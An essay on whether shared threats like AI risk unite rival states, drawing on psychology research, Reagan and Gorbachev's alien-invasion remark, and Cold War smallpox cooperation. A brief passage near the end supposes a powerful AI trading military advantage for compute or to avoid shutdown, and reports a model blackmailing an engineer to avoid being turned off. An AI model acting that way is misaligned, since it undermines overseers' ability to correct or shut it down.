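According to intergroup threat theory, people dislike an outgroup more when they think it endangers them. The threat can be realistic (to their safety, jobs or wealth) or symbolic (to their values and identity). In 2006, Riek, Mania and Gaertner combined 95 samples in a meta-analysis and found that five types of threat were associated with more negative attitudes toward the outgroup. The link looks solid, although dislike can also make a group seem threatening.

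In those studies, though, the outgroup was the threat. The meta-analysis is therefore a good guide to how Americans will feel about China if they fear Chinese AI, but a poor one if they fear AI in general.

Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019), in *Unite against*, studied the second kind of case, where the danger comes from outside both groups. They tested whether a common threat weakens even the automatic habit of sorting people into categories. Psychologists usually measure this habit with a memory test in which participants see statements from several speakers and later try to recall who said what. Someone who often confuses one Black speaker with another, but rarely with a white one, has been sorting the speakers by race.

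Flade and colleagues tested 183 people in the United States, then 144, and found that a common threat reduced sorting by race. They also studied the division between Israeli Jews and Arabs. In *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, Flade adds that the effect did not require the speakers to like each other, share a goal or cooperate, and that it appeared even when the common enemy did not directly threaten the participants.

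This is experimental support for the common-enemy hypothesis, but sorting strangers a little less by race during an experiment is very different from trusting a rival government.

### Reminders of death

Warnings about extinction make people think about dying, and terror management theory predicts that this will make them more hostile. According to the theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their own culture's beliefs, so they react badly to anyone who does not share them.

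Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's main proponents, and three colleagues tested it on Iranian and American students in 2006 (University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions*, 2006). In Iran, 40 undergraduates heard two statements, supposedly by fellow students, one for and one against martyrdom attacks on American targets. Students normally preferred the speaker who opposed the attacks. Those who had first answered questions about their own death preferred the one who supported them, and were more willing to consider joining the cause.

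In the American experiment, 127 students at Rutgers University thought about death, the September 11 attacks or dental pain. Thinking about death or the attacks increased support for extreme military action, including pre-emptive strikes and the use of nuclear weapons, especially among conservatives. If people generally respond this way, warnings about AI could make people in both rival states more willing to support an attack on the other.

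The theory has since done badly in replications. In 2010, Burke and colleagues estimated that death reminders shift attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations on average, which is a large effect. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, repeated one of the theory's core experiments, from 1994, with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories. The effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), so the true effect may well be zero. The original result failed to replicate whether or not the original researchers helped.

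Other replications have failed too. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two failed attempts to increase patriotism with reminders of death, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) describe more failures in *Not so terrifying after all?*. The theory has had one recent success, a *Registered Replication Report* in which researchers in 22 laboratories tested 3,447 people and confirmed that an experimenter can make people think about death. It is still doubtful whether those thoughts lead to hostility.

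None of these replications measured support for bombing, so they do not directly refute the 2006 results. But a finding from 40 Iranian students deserves little weight when the mechanism behind it fails to replicate in much larger samples.

### Climate change, safety and scarcity

Like uncontrolled AI, climate change is a danger that people create and that threatens everyone. Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen (2024) summarise several experiments, including work that Fritsche and colleagues published in 2012. In these experiments, reminding Europeans or North Americans of climate change increased authoritarian attitudes, ethnocentrism, racism and hostility toward groups such as drug dealers.

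Also in 2012, Pyszczynski and colleagues concluded from three experiments, one of them in the Middle East, that awareness of the shared threat of climate change can reduce support for war "at least under some circumstances", according to Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War*.

Both findings could be right. A frightened person might want stricter discipline at home and fewer wars abroad, and attitudes toward drug dealers may differ from attitudes toward foreign states. But ethnocentrism and racism do affect how people see foreigners, so this distinction cannot explain the whole difference. Pyszczynski's experiments also stressed that the threat was shared, which a simple reminder of the threat may not do.

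Miao, Liu and colleagues, a group of psychologists in China, offer a better-tested explanation in *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity* (2024). In three studies of 840 people in total, about war, air pollution and climate change, they described a crisis to some participants as a threat to resources and to others as a threat to safety. In each study, the resource description reduced cooperation between groups and the safety description increased it. In the climate study, the difference arose because the descriptions changed how much people pursued their own group's interests.

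The same team's *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?* had found something similar for pandemics and earthquakes. A common threat increased cooperation more when people thought resources were plentiful than when they thought resources were scarce.

AI fits both descriptions. A warning about losing control of AI is about safety, while a warning about falling behind in chips or computing power is about resources, and a politician can easily give both in one speech. If these results carry over to AI, the second warning would undo some of the good the first does.

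### Two opposite findings about machines

The experiments closest to AI are about robots and automation. Two papers from 2020 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether machines bring human groups together.

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reasoned that robots are so different from people that the differences between people would look small beside them. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but both are made of flesh and blood. Thinking about robots should therefore strengthen what they call panhumanism, a feeling of closeness to all humans, which is the widest form of common ingroup identity. They tested this in six studies with more than 3,000 people:

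| Study | People | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Rated their anxiety about robots and answered questions about human outgroups | More anxiety about robots went with less prejudice (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots were taking jobs, or that robots were a fad | Less prejudice after the first article, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 3 | 599 | Rated outgroups for roles such as doctor or child's spouse; half also rated a robot | Outgroups scored 7.7 points higher, out of 100, among people who also rated a robot |
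| 4 | 729 | Shared out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot workers | White participants' average shortfall for minority workers was $1.50 with robots and $4.37 without |
| 5 | 583 | Wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or breakfast | No overall difference in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Read that robots may soon marry people and run for office, or read a neutral text | Outgroups scored 5.2 points higher, out of 100, after the robot text |

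Jackson and colleagues combined the studies and estimate that thinking about robots reduces prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but fairly consistent effect.

Several of the studies' results have other possible explanations. In Study 1, before the main analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from their ratings. This removes a general habit of giving high or low ratings, but it also pushes the remaining scores toward negative correlations. Study 2 had no neutral article, so reading that robots were a fad may also have changed people's answers.

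In Study 3, some participants had to consider "an advanced humanoid robot" as a husband or wife for their child. An immigrant may look like a better match by comparison, even to someone who feels no closer to humanity. Study 6 told people to consider how they might feel about other humans once robots became more common, which strongly hinted at the expected answer.

Study 5 may be the fairest test, because it compared writing about robots with writing about something unrelated. People who wrote about robots put about one more of the 12 human groups in the same category as themselves than the comparison group did, but they were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar sorting task distracted people.

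Studies 3 and 4 also did not present robots as a danger. The robots in Study 4 lived and worked beside humans as rough equals. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a shared threat is not necessary for the effect. In a newspaper commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), they compare robot workers to the aliens whose attack unites humanity in the film *Independence Day*, but the robots in Study 4 were co-workers awaiting a bonus, not attackers. The results therefore mostly support the idea that people feel closer to each other beside something non-human, and give less support to the idea that a common enemy unites them.

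Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz ran 12 studies with 31,581 people for *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. Seven used existing surveys from the United States and Europe, covering 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also tended to have more negative attitudes toward immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this held after the researchers accounted for political ideology and for worries about inflation, trade unions and companies moving jobs abroad.

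Four more studies linked concern about automation to support for stricter immigration policies, apparently because people who worried about automation also saw immigrants as a threat to their jobs and values. In the last study, participants decided whom a company should lay off. Those who read that the company was adopting technology to replace workers chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring.

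### Why the two papers disagree

The surveys directly contradict Jackson's Study 1 and are much stronger evidence, since they cover three decades and many thousands of people. Other data from Jackson and colleagues support the surveys. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years had larger increases in prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. Living through automation seems to have a worse effect than thinking about robots for a few minutes.

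The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Jackson and colleagues presented machines to participants as characters with photographs, jobs and marriage prospects, while Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked about automation as an economic force that takes people's jobs. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a humanoid robot may look like a member of another group, while a self-checkout counter just makes people compete harder for the remaining work. This explanation is plausible, but they left testing it to future research.

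The participants also had different things to divide. In Jackson's Study 4, everyone in the community had a salary that covered the necessities, and the bonuses paid for things like clothing and jewellery. In the layoff study, someone had to lose a job. Miao and colleagues' results on scarcity would predict more discrimination in the layoff study, although nobody designed the two experiments to be compared.

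A third difference is that immigrants are an easy target for blame. *Misattributed blame* (2021) uses a 2016 national survey of Americans to show that workers at higher risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour limits on immigration. It argues that people tend to blame foreigners for the effects of automation on their jobs.

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three studies to test whether telling people about automation would redirect their anger, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Participants saw evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs, but their views on immigration and trade did not change. By analogy, a government that already blames its rival may keep doing so even if scientists explain that the real danger is AI.

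The few more recent studies of AI itself have mixed results. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* builds on Jackson's argument and links experience with AI to a stronger sense of belonging to humankind. This is a correlation, so people who already felt that way may simply use AI more.

*Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people interacted with robots or virtual assistants that showed strong emotional intelligence. Participants came to see the machines as more human, and could then see other people as less human. The effect in Jackson's studies depends on machines seeming alien, so it may weaken as AI becomes better at conversation. A superintelligence that people saw as a likeable colleague would be unlikely to unite them against it, even if it were very dangerous.

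### Covid-19 and the search for a culprit

Covid-19 endangered both Americans and Chinese, and it should have been a good opportunity for their governments to cooperate, but they spent much of 2020 blaming each other. *Patriotism, nationalism, and evaluations of the government's handling of the coronavirus crisis* reports that President Trump regularly called it the "Chinese virus" and that American officials repeatedly said it had leaked from a Chinese laboratory. China dismissed these accusations as attempts to damage its image. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

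*American prejudice during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huber, Brietzke and colleagues, 2022) cites police data from 16 large American cities, where hate crimes against Asian Americans rose by 145% from 2019 to 2020 while hate crimes overall fell by 6%. By July 2020, 31% of Asian Americans said they had experienced racist slurs or jokes since the pandemic began.

Huber and colleagues also surveyed 932 US residents in May 2020. They asked how much people feared catching the virus and how warmly they felt toward a typical person from the United States, China, Italy, Japan and Greece. Italy was a useful comparison because it also had a severe outbreak but nobody called it the source of the virus. Participants rated Italy's outbreak as slightly worse than China's.

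| Typical person from | Average warmth | Correlation between fear of infection and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.0 | 0.09 |
| Italy | 15.3 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Japan | 14.8 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Greece | 14.5 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| China | 12.6 | −0.07 |

People who feared the virus more felt slightly warmer toward Americans and slightly cooler toward Chinese people, but no cooler toward Italians. This is what one would expect if people turn against whoever they blame. But fear of infection accounted for only about half of 1% of the differences in warmth toward Chinese people, and the link was significant only among participants who were already highly prejudiced. On average, participants were far cooler toward Chinese people than fear could explain.

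*The Pandemic and the "Perpetual Foreigner"* also found that among white Americans in the summer of 2020, neither local case rates nor people's sense of their own risk predicted whether they saw Asian people as less American. So the danger itself probably did little to create hostility. Older prejudice, a trade war that began before the pandemic, and politicians who assigned blame are more likely causes, though these surveys cannot separate their effects.

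Anxiety about Covid-19 was also associated with hostility unrelated to the virus's origin. *I hate you when I am anxious* linked this anxiety to hatred of political opponents in a small first study and again in a US survey. The US survey took place two weeks after the storming of the Capitol, so respondents had other reasons for hatred. *When Fear Breeds Division*, by Xie, Zeng and colleagues, reports four studies outside the West in which threats increased dislike of people with opposing opinions. A frightening AI accident could similarly increase hostility within each country between those who want restraint and those who want to race.

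Like Covid-19, an AI accident would probably start in one country, so each government would have a reason to hide its own failures and publicise the other's. The two governments quarrelled over Covid-19 even without a prize to compete for, and AI offers one, so the prospects for cooperation look worse.

### What seems to decide the direction

The effect of a threat on hostility depends a good deal on whether people can identify a culprit. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) tested something close to this in an American survey experiment. When they stressed that foreigners had made the automation technology, respondents put more weight on regulation, such as tariffs, and less on redistribution at home. The two cases differed only in where the technology was made. The experiment measured policy preferences, not hatred, so it is an inference that a foreign-made AI accident would cause hostility between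 nations, though Covid-19 makes it a reasonable one.

A threat that people blame on their own side might have the opposite effect. *The Intergroup and Intragroup Dynamics of Group Threat*, a review of research, concludes that threats from another group often increase polarisation, while threats from within people's own group may improve relations with other groups. An American who worries mainly about American AI companies may therefore be more open to a deal with China than one who worries mainly about Chinese companies. This is also an inference, because the review is about groups in general.

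Researchers have also tested the effect of reminding people of a shared identity. In *Does a common ingroup identity reduce intergroup threat?*, Democrats and Republicans felt less threatened by each other, and liked each other more, when experimenters emphasised that they were all Americans. Americans and Chinese share no country, so their common identity would have to be as humans. Jackson's last two studies suggest that machines can make people identify more with humanity, but a real danger may strengthen national identity at the same time. *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) reports that shared threats made people more patriotic, based on three studies with 955 people. Patriotism need not mean hostility to foreigners, but it could make concessions to a rival harder to justify to the public.

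The type of threat to identity may also matter. In *United as one?*, Bukowski, de Lemus and colleagues ran four studies with 2,772 people during the pandemic and distinguished threats to personal identity from threats to group identity. These threats could lead people to see everyone as one group or as separate groups in a coalition, and the two views had opposite implications for prejudice against ethnic minorities. Slogans about unity may therefore have different effects depending on which view they encourage.

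*Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) argues that existing relations also shape whether a common threat helps or hinders cooperation. Most of the experiments in which threat softened hostility used groups that live in the same country and share a government. The effect would probably be weaker between two nuclear powers that spy on each other.

Whether people feel able to act is the least tested condition. None of the experiments above changed how much people could do about the threat and then measured their hostility. But this condition would help explain several results. People who feel helpless may turn to the strongest group they belong to, usually their country, and look for someone to punish. The boys at Robbers Cave, by contrast, could work on the problem themselves. If this guess is right, warnings about AI are more likely to reduce hostility when they include a specific step both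 countries can take than when they only describe the danger.

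## The alien invasion that Reagan put to Gorbachev

Psychologists have tested the effects of common threats on students and volunteers, but Ronald Reagan raised one with the leader of a rival superpower. At their first meeting, a summit in Geneva in November 1985, he told the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that an attack from space would unite their countries. Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, though the timing alone doesn't show that the idea helped.

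### What Reagan said at Geneva

The firmest evidence is a toast Reagan gave on the evening of 19 November, at a dinner the Gorbachevs hosted at the Soviet mission. According to the American notes in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026), he repeated what he had just told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. If people found out that aliens were approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth, he said, the knowledge would unite all the peoples of the world. The notes, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985) also reproduces, stayed secret until 2000.

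Gorbachev told the better-known, more dramatic version in a 2009 television interview, transcribed in NewsBusters' *Gorbachev on PBS* (2009). He recalled a private fireside conversation in which Reagan suddenly asked whether he would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev remembered answering, "No doubt about it," and Reagan promised the same in return. Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War* places the exchange on a walk the two leaders took with only their interpreters. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, also took part in the 2009 interview, but he could not confirm the story first-hand because he had not been with them.

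The American notes don't confirm it either, since they contain nothing about aliens. According to the notes, the two men talked only about Reagan's old films on the walk to the fireside, and their conversation there was about missiles. An interpreter may have left out a remark that seemed frivolous.

In *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985), Reagan told pupils in Maryland on 4 December that he had privately asked Gorbachev to think how easy their task would be if "some other species, from another planet" threatened the world. He said they would forget their "little local differences". He seems to have added the passage on the day, because it is not in the text that the White House prepared for reporters, *Remarks by the President to Fallston High School Students and Faculty* (1985).

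Reagan certainly put the idea to Gorbachev over dinner, and probably in private too. The evidence that Gorbachev promised to help is his own recollection 23 years later. In the toast and the school speech, the aliens threaten everyone, but in Gorbachev's recollection they attack only the United States. That would be a much harder test of the hypothesis, since the Soviet Union might have gained by staying out. In either case, Gorbachev could agree without giving anything up.

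### Two offers on the same day

The two leaders also discussed real dangers that day, and these are better evidence of how rivals behave.

In the morning, Gorbachev passed on a confidential forecast by Soviet scientists that a major earthquake would probably strike California and Nevada within three years. They put the chance of one of magnitude 7 or 7.5 at two-thirds. Gorbachev offered to have them give American scientists all the details.

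In the afternoon, Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned shield against nuclear missiles, with everyone if America developed it first. He compared it to the gas masks that countries kept after they had agreed to ban poison gas. He also named a common enemy, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, as the kind of person who might drop a nuclear weapon on the White House.

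Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan. He asked why the Soviet Union should trust an American promise to share the shield when the United States did not trust the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He thought a shield would be useful mainly to a country that had struck first and wanted to stop a weakened retaliation.

An earthquake forecast gives neither side a military advantage, so it was easy to share. A shield could have protected both countries, but whichever country built it first would also have been able to threaten the other.

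### Gorbachev's answer

Gorbachev replied in public in February 1987, at a Moscow forum on nuclear disarmament. In *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee* (Gorbachev, 1987), he recalled Reagan's remark and said he would not dispute it, though it might be "premature to worry" about such an invasion. He said nuclear weapons were the more urgent problem, and that there was "no roof on earth or in space" that could protect anyone from a nuclear storm. The roof in space was presumably a dig at SDI. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov also expressed deep doubts about SDI at the forum, according to Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*.

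Reagan took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly in September 1987, saying that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat (Reagan Library, 1987). He then asked, "is not an alien force already among us?", meaning war and the threat of war. By then, both leaders had replaced the invaders with a danger that their own governments had created.

Reagan's aides tried and failed to keep the subject out of this speech and others, and it confused many of the delegates, according to The Fiscal Times' *Ronald Reagan, 1987* (2013). Greenewald's *Ronald Reagan's Own Handwriting Emphasizes Importance of Alien Threat Reference* describes a handwritten note in which Reagan made sure that what he called his "fantasy" stayed in. History News Network's *Ronald Reagan and the Day the Earth Stood Still* reports that Colin Powell, one of Reagan's national security advisers,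 rolled his eyes at the "little green men", and that Shultz thought the references naive. Reagan raised the subject again in Chicago in 1988, when someone asked him about the most important need in international relations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens*.

### Older versions of the idea

Others had this thought before Reagan. At the end of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the narrator says the Martian invasion spread a sense of humanity's common good, although bacteria, not an alliance of nations, killed the Martians. The American philosopher John Dewey is often credited with saying in 1917 that the best way to unite the world's nations would be an attack from another planet.

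History News Network traces Reagan's version to a 1951 film, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which a visitor called Klaatu lands in Washington with a powerful robot. His civilisation has built such robots to destroy any society that resorts to war, and he warns humanity to live in peace or face obliteration. The film's idea differs from Reagan's because a stronger power would keep the peace among humans by threatening to punish them, much as the staff at Robbers Cave could stop the boys' fights.

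In *Watchmen*, a 1986–87 comic by Alan Moore and Dave Gibbons, a former superhero fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the superpowers step back from nuclear war. The peace depends on the hoax staying secret. A government that suspected scientists of exaggerating the danger from AI to get a treaty would have a similar reason to abandon the treaty.

### Whether the remark changed anything

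The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet medium-range land-based missiles. The timing gives little reason to think the alien metaphor helped bring it about. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, four years before Geneva, and when he spoke to the United Nations about an alien threat, he also announced that the two governments had already agreed on the treaty in principle.

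At the fireside in Geneva, Gorbachev insisted on linking nuclear cuts to a halt on space weapons, and asked how a deal on medium-range missiles would treat British and French ones. The treaty became possible once he dropped both points, and he didn't drop the link to space weapons until the end of February 1987. Anyone who credits the metaphor with helping to produce the treaty therefore has to explain the delay of more than a year.

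There are several better explanations for the change. Gorbachev said in the Moscow speech that Soviet foreign policy now depended more than ever on domestic policy, because he wanted to spend the country's resources on reform. He later called the domestic reasons for his reforms "undoubtedly the main ones" in The Nation's *Gorbachev on 1989*, but added that the danger of nuclear war was no less significant. The National Security Archive (2005) emphasises the people he promoted, including Shevardnadze and the reformer Alexander Yakovlev, and describes his first year in power as a time when he and Reagan built trust and learned a great deal.

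Reagan had changed as well. History News Network reports that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him "greatly depressed" and that in his second term he listened less to hawks. It counts the film as one influence among many. The Hoover Institution's *Introductory Essay*, which opens a book by American and Russian scholars and officials, treats the end of the Cold War as a long process whose decisive event is still disputed.

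These accounts describe a real shared danger, so they give the common-enemy hypothesis some support. But both countries had lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without abolishing any class of missile. Something else had to change before they acted on it, and the most obvious candidates are the Soviet leadership and its plans for the economy.

To credit the alien remark with changing Soviet policy, a historian would need evidence from the Soviet side, such as minutes or an aide's diary, in which Gorbachev gives the remark as a reason to trust Reagan. The historian would also need a Soviet concession that this trust explains better than the need for reform does. The best candidate is Gorbachev's proposal in January 1986, two months after the Geneva summit, to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. But he had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, before he met Reagan, so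 he was already moving in that direction.

The remark may have had a smaller effect. Gorbachev remembered it well enough to bring it up in 1987 and again in 2009, and it could have helped convince him that Reagan did not see the Soviet Union as a permanent enemy. But in the Moscow speech he rejected the view that trust must come before disarmament and joint projects. He thought countries came to trust each other by solving problems together. Reagan, however, had argued at Geneva that if the two leaders first removed their suspicions, the other questions would resolve themselves. The Robbers Cave results support Gorbachev's view, since the boys there made peace by working together on a real task, pulling a truck.

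### How far AI resembles an invader

Geoffrey Hinton has called AI systems alien beings, but in the 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, he also compared them to a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but will be dangerous when it grows up. The cub is a better guide than the aliens to what governments will do, because its owner chose to raise it and enjoys having it.

If Reagan was right that an alien invasion would unite the superpowers, they would have cooperated by building more weapons as fast as they could, since restraint would have left both exposed to the invaders. With AI, the most important form of cooperation is an agreement to build less. Even proof that invaders unite rivals would therefore show only that rivals can arm together, and it is much easier to persuade generals and companies to do that than to slow down.

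The fact that people build AI is also a reason for hope, because governments can decide not to build a system that nobody knows how to control. They would have no such choice about an alien invasion. But human involvement also gives rival states someone to blame. China would have no reason to accuse American engineers of carelessness if aliens landed in Nevada. It would have one after an accident at an American AI laboratory, and the quarrel over Covid-19 suggests that it would make the accusation forcefully.

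Invaders would also offer neither side a prize. If winning the race in the two-state example were worth no more than losing it, racing would add risk and bring nothing, so each state would hold back however small the danger and whatever its rival did. Much of the appeal of Reagan's story comes from leaving out the prize. AI offers the prospect of wealth and military power, so the danger has to be large enough to outweigh them before states will hold back.

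Ownership lets each government trust its own AI and fear only the other's, and it also complicates defence. Hinton wants research on making the most powerful AI systems benevolent, so that they can control malicious ones. Gorbachev's question about the shield that Reagan offered at Geneva would apply to such a guardian too: why should a rival believe that the owner would share it? A system strong enough to defeat every hostile AI could probably defeat a rival's defences as well, so joint research on guardians might look to each side like a weapons programme.

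An AI with goals of its own would be easier to rally people against than a technical fault, but it could also make a deal with one rival against the other. When Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519, the people of Tlaxcala fought him at first, then joined him against their old enemies, the Aztecs. Reagan implicitly assumed that the invaders would attack everyone at once and make no offers.

An AI far more capable than today's language models could promise one government a decisive military advantage in return for more computing power, or for not being switched off. Each government would then have to trust its rival to refuse the same offer, which would make any alliance against the AI unstable. Hinton said in the same interview that language models were already very good at persuading people, and he mentioned one that had decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off.

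Finally, the danger from AI is easier to doubt than a fleet of alien spacecraft would be. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at about 20%, but says that all such numbers are "just gut feelings". Two governments can easily disagree about such estimates, and the less worried one has a reason to race. Even a government that shares Hinton's estimate may decide that AI is still too weak to be a threat.

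The closest match to Reagan's invasion would be an AI that had escaped every government's control and was attacking all of them. Nobody would own it or expect to profit from it, and its hostility would be obvious. The United States and China might well help each other then, if the AI did not divide them first. But by then it would be too late for restraint to prevent the danger, and they would be cooperating to shut the AI down.

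## Cold War cooperation on smallpox and crisis communication

By the time Reagan and Gorbachev met and discussed a hypothetical alien invasion, their countries had already cooperated against two real dangers. They had helped to wipe out smallpox, and they had set up ways to avoid a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Supporters of cooperation on AI often cite these cases, but shared danger was only part of the reason for each.

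### Why the superpowers fought smallpox

In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the historian Erez Manela cites an estimate that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as died in all the century's wars. The most common form killed about a third of those who caught it. By the 1950s, vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America, but it was still widespread in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil.

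In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. He was speaking in Minneapolis at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), with the first Soviet delegation to attend in the WHO's ten-year history. Zhdanov appealed to countries' self-interest. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Because of air travel, even countries far from any outbreak had to keep vaccinating. He argued that one worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever, and he promised 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

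This was a good argument from shared danger, and the United States ignored it for seven years. Since 1955 the WHO had been running a malaria campaign that the Americans largely paid for and in which the Soviets had no role. Moscow saw the campaign as a bid for influence in poor countries, a view Manela finds somewhat justified, and the Soviet smallpox proposal was a bid to take the lead. The Assembly adopted the smallpox goal in 1959 but gave it very little money. For several years the programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

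The danger from smallpox was much the same in 1965 as in 1958, so it cannot explain why the Americans changed their minds. Manela points to other causes. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. American epidemiologists had concluded that smallpox was an easier target, since a good vaccine existed, the virus could not persist in animals, and nearly everyone who could spread it had visible symptoms. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to repair it. In May 1965 he pledged American help to end smallpox within a decade.

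American officials told foreign audiences that the campaign rose above the Cold War, but one argued at home that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". Reinhardt, in *The End of a Global Pox*, goes further than Manela and treats the whole programme as an exercise of American power. Competition for influence thus delayed American support at first and later helped produce it.

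### How the campaign worked

The WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was killing an estimated two million people a year. D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist on loan from the US government, ran the programme. The Soviets objected to him at first because the campaign had been their idea. A year later, a Soviet official, Dmitry Venediktov, told Henderson that the Soviets had checked him out, considered him honest and would support him fully.

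The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine the campaign used, while the United States gave about 190 million. The programme cost $98 million. About a third came from the WHO and other international bodies, and the United States, their leading donor, gave another $25 million directly. Most of the roughly 150,000 field workers worked in their own countries. The campaign had planned to vaccinate everyone, but soon switched to finding outbreaks early and vaccinating the people around them. Cases reached zero in 1977, and the WHO certified the eradication in 1980.

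Manela thinks the collaboration survived partly because presidents and general secretaries paid little attention to it. Once they had approved the programme, officials such as Henderson and Venediktov ran it and dealt with problems quietly. When batches of Soviet vaccine were poor, for example, Henderson raised it in private. The WHO also helped, because each superpower could let it take credit that neither would have conceded to the other. Henderson recalled only one real failure in the relationship, when the Soviet co-author of the final report refused to let it mention a phrase from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn that the staff had adopted as a motto. Based on the archives, Manela thinks relations were more fragile than Henderson remembered.

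AI is unlikely to receive as little political attention as smallpox did. Leaders already discuss it at summits, and a president who has called it a race cannot easily leave it to the equivalent of health officials.

### The secret smallpox weapon

While the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, its military was working on smallpox as a weapon, as it had been since long before the campaign. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a smallpox weapon as perhaps the most powerful product of the country's early biological programme, which grew after the Second World War.

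In the summer of 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, after more than ten years without a case in the country. *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) describes how a young fisheries technician fell ill after a research voyage. Ten people caught the disease and three died. Officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. They guessed that the virus had come from Afghanistan, not knowing that the ship had sailed near an island where the defence ministry tested biological weapons in the open air.

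Three decades later, Alan Zelicoff, an American scientist, concluded that the wind had probably carried the virus from a weapons test to the ship. This was a reconstruction, but a participant supports it. In an interview reported by the Los Angeles Times (2002), Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet general, said he had told the head of the KGB about the smallpox "recipe" from the island.

The Soviet programme then expanded. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. At about the same time, according to Zilinskas, Soviet leaders approved a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, has written that a Soviet institute tested a smallpox weapon as late as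 1990. If so, the test took place ten years after the WHO declared the disease eradicated. By then the virus would have been a more effective weapon, because countries had stopped vaccinating and fewer people were immune.

The vaccine that the Soviet Union donated worked and saved a great many lives. The Soviet government kept its promise to donate it, which required giving up no military advantage and which anyone could check by counting doses. During some of the same years, it broke its promise to give up biological weapons, including smallpox. Keeping that promise would have meant losing a military advantage, and there were no inspections to check compliance.

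A government could likewise share AI safety research while a secret project built the kind of system the research was meant to prevent. The scientists who shared it might be sincere and unaware of the project, just as the doctors in Aralsk apparently knew nothing about the test site. Good relations between American and Chinese researchers would therefore be weak evidence of what either military was doing.

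### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and threatened to invade. Official messages between the two governments typically took six hours to arrive, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. The Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the first settlement offer, a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Before they had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Days later, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

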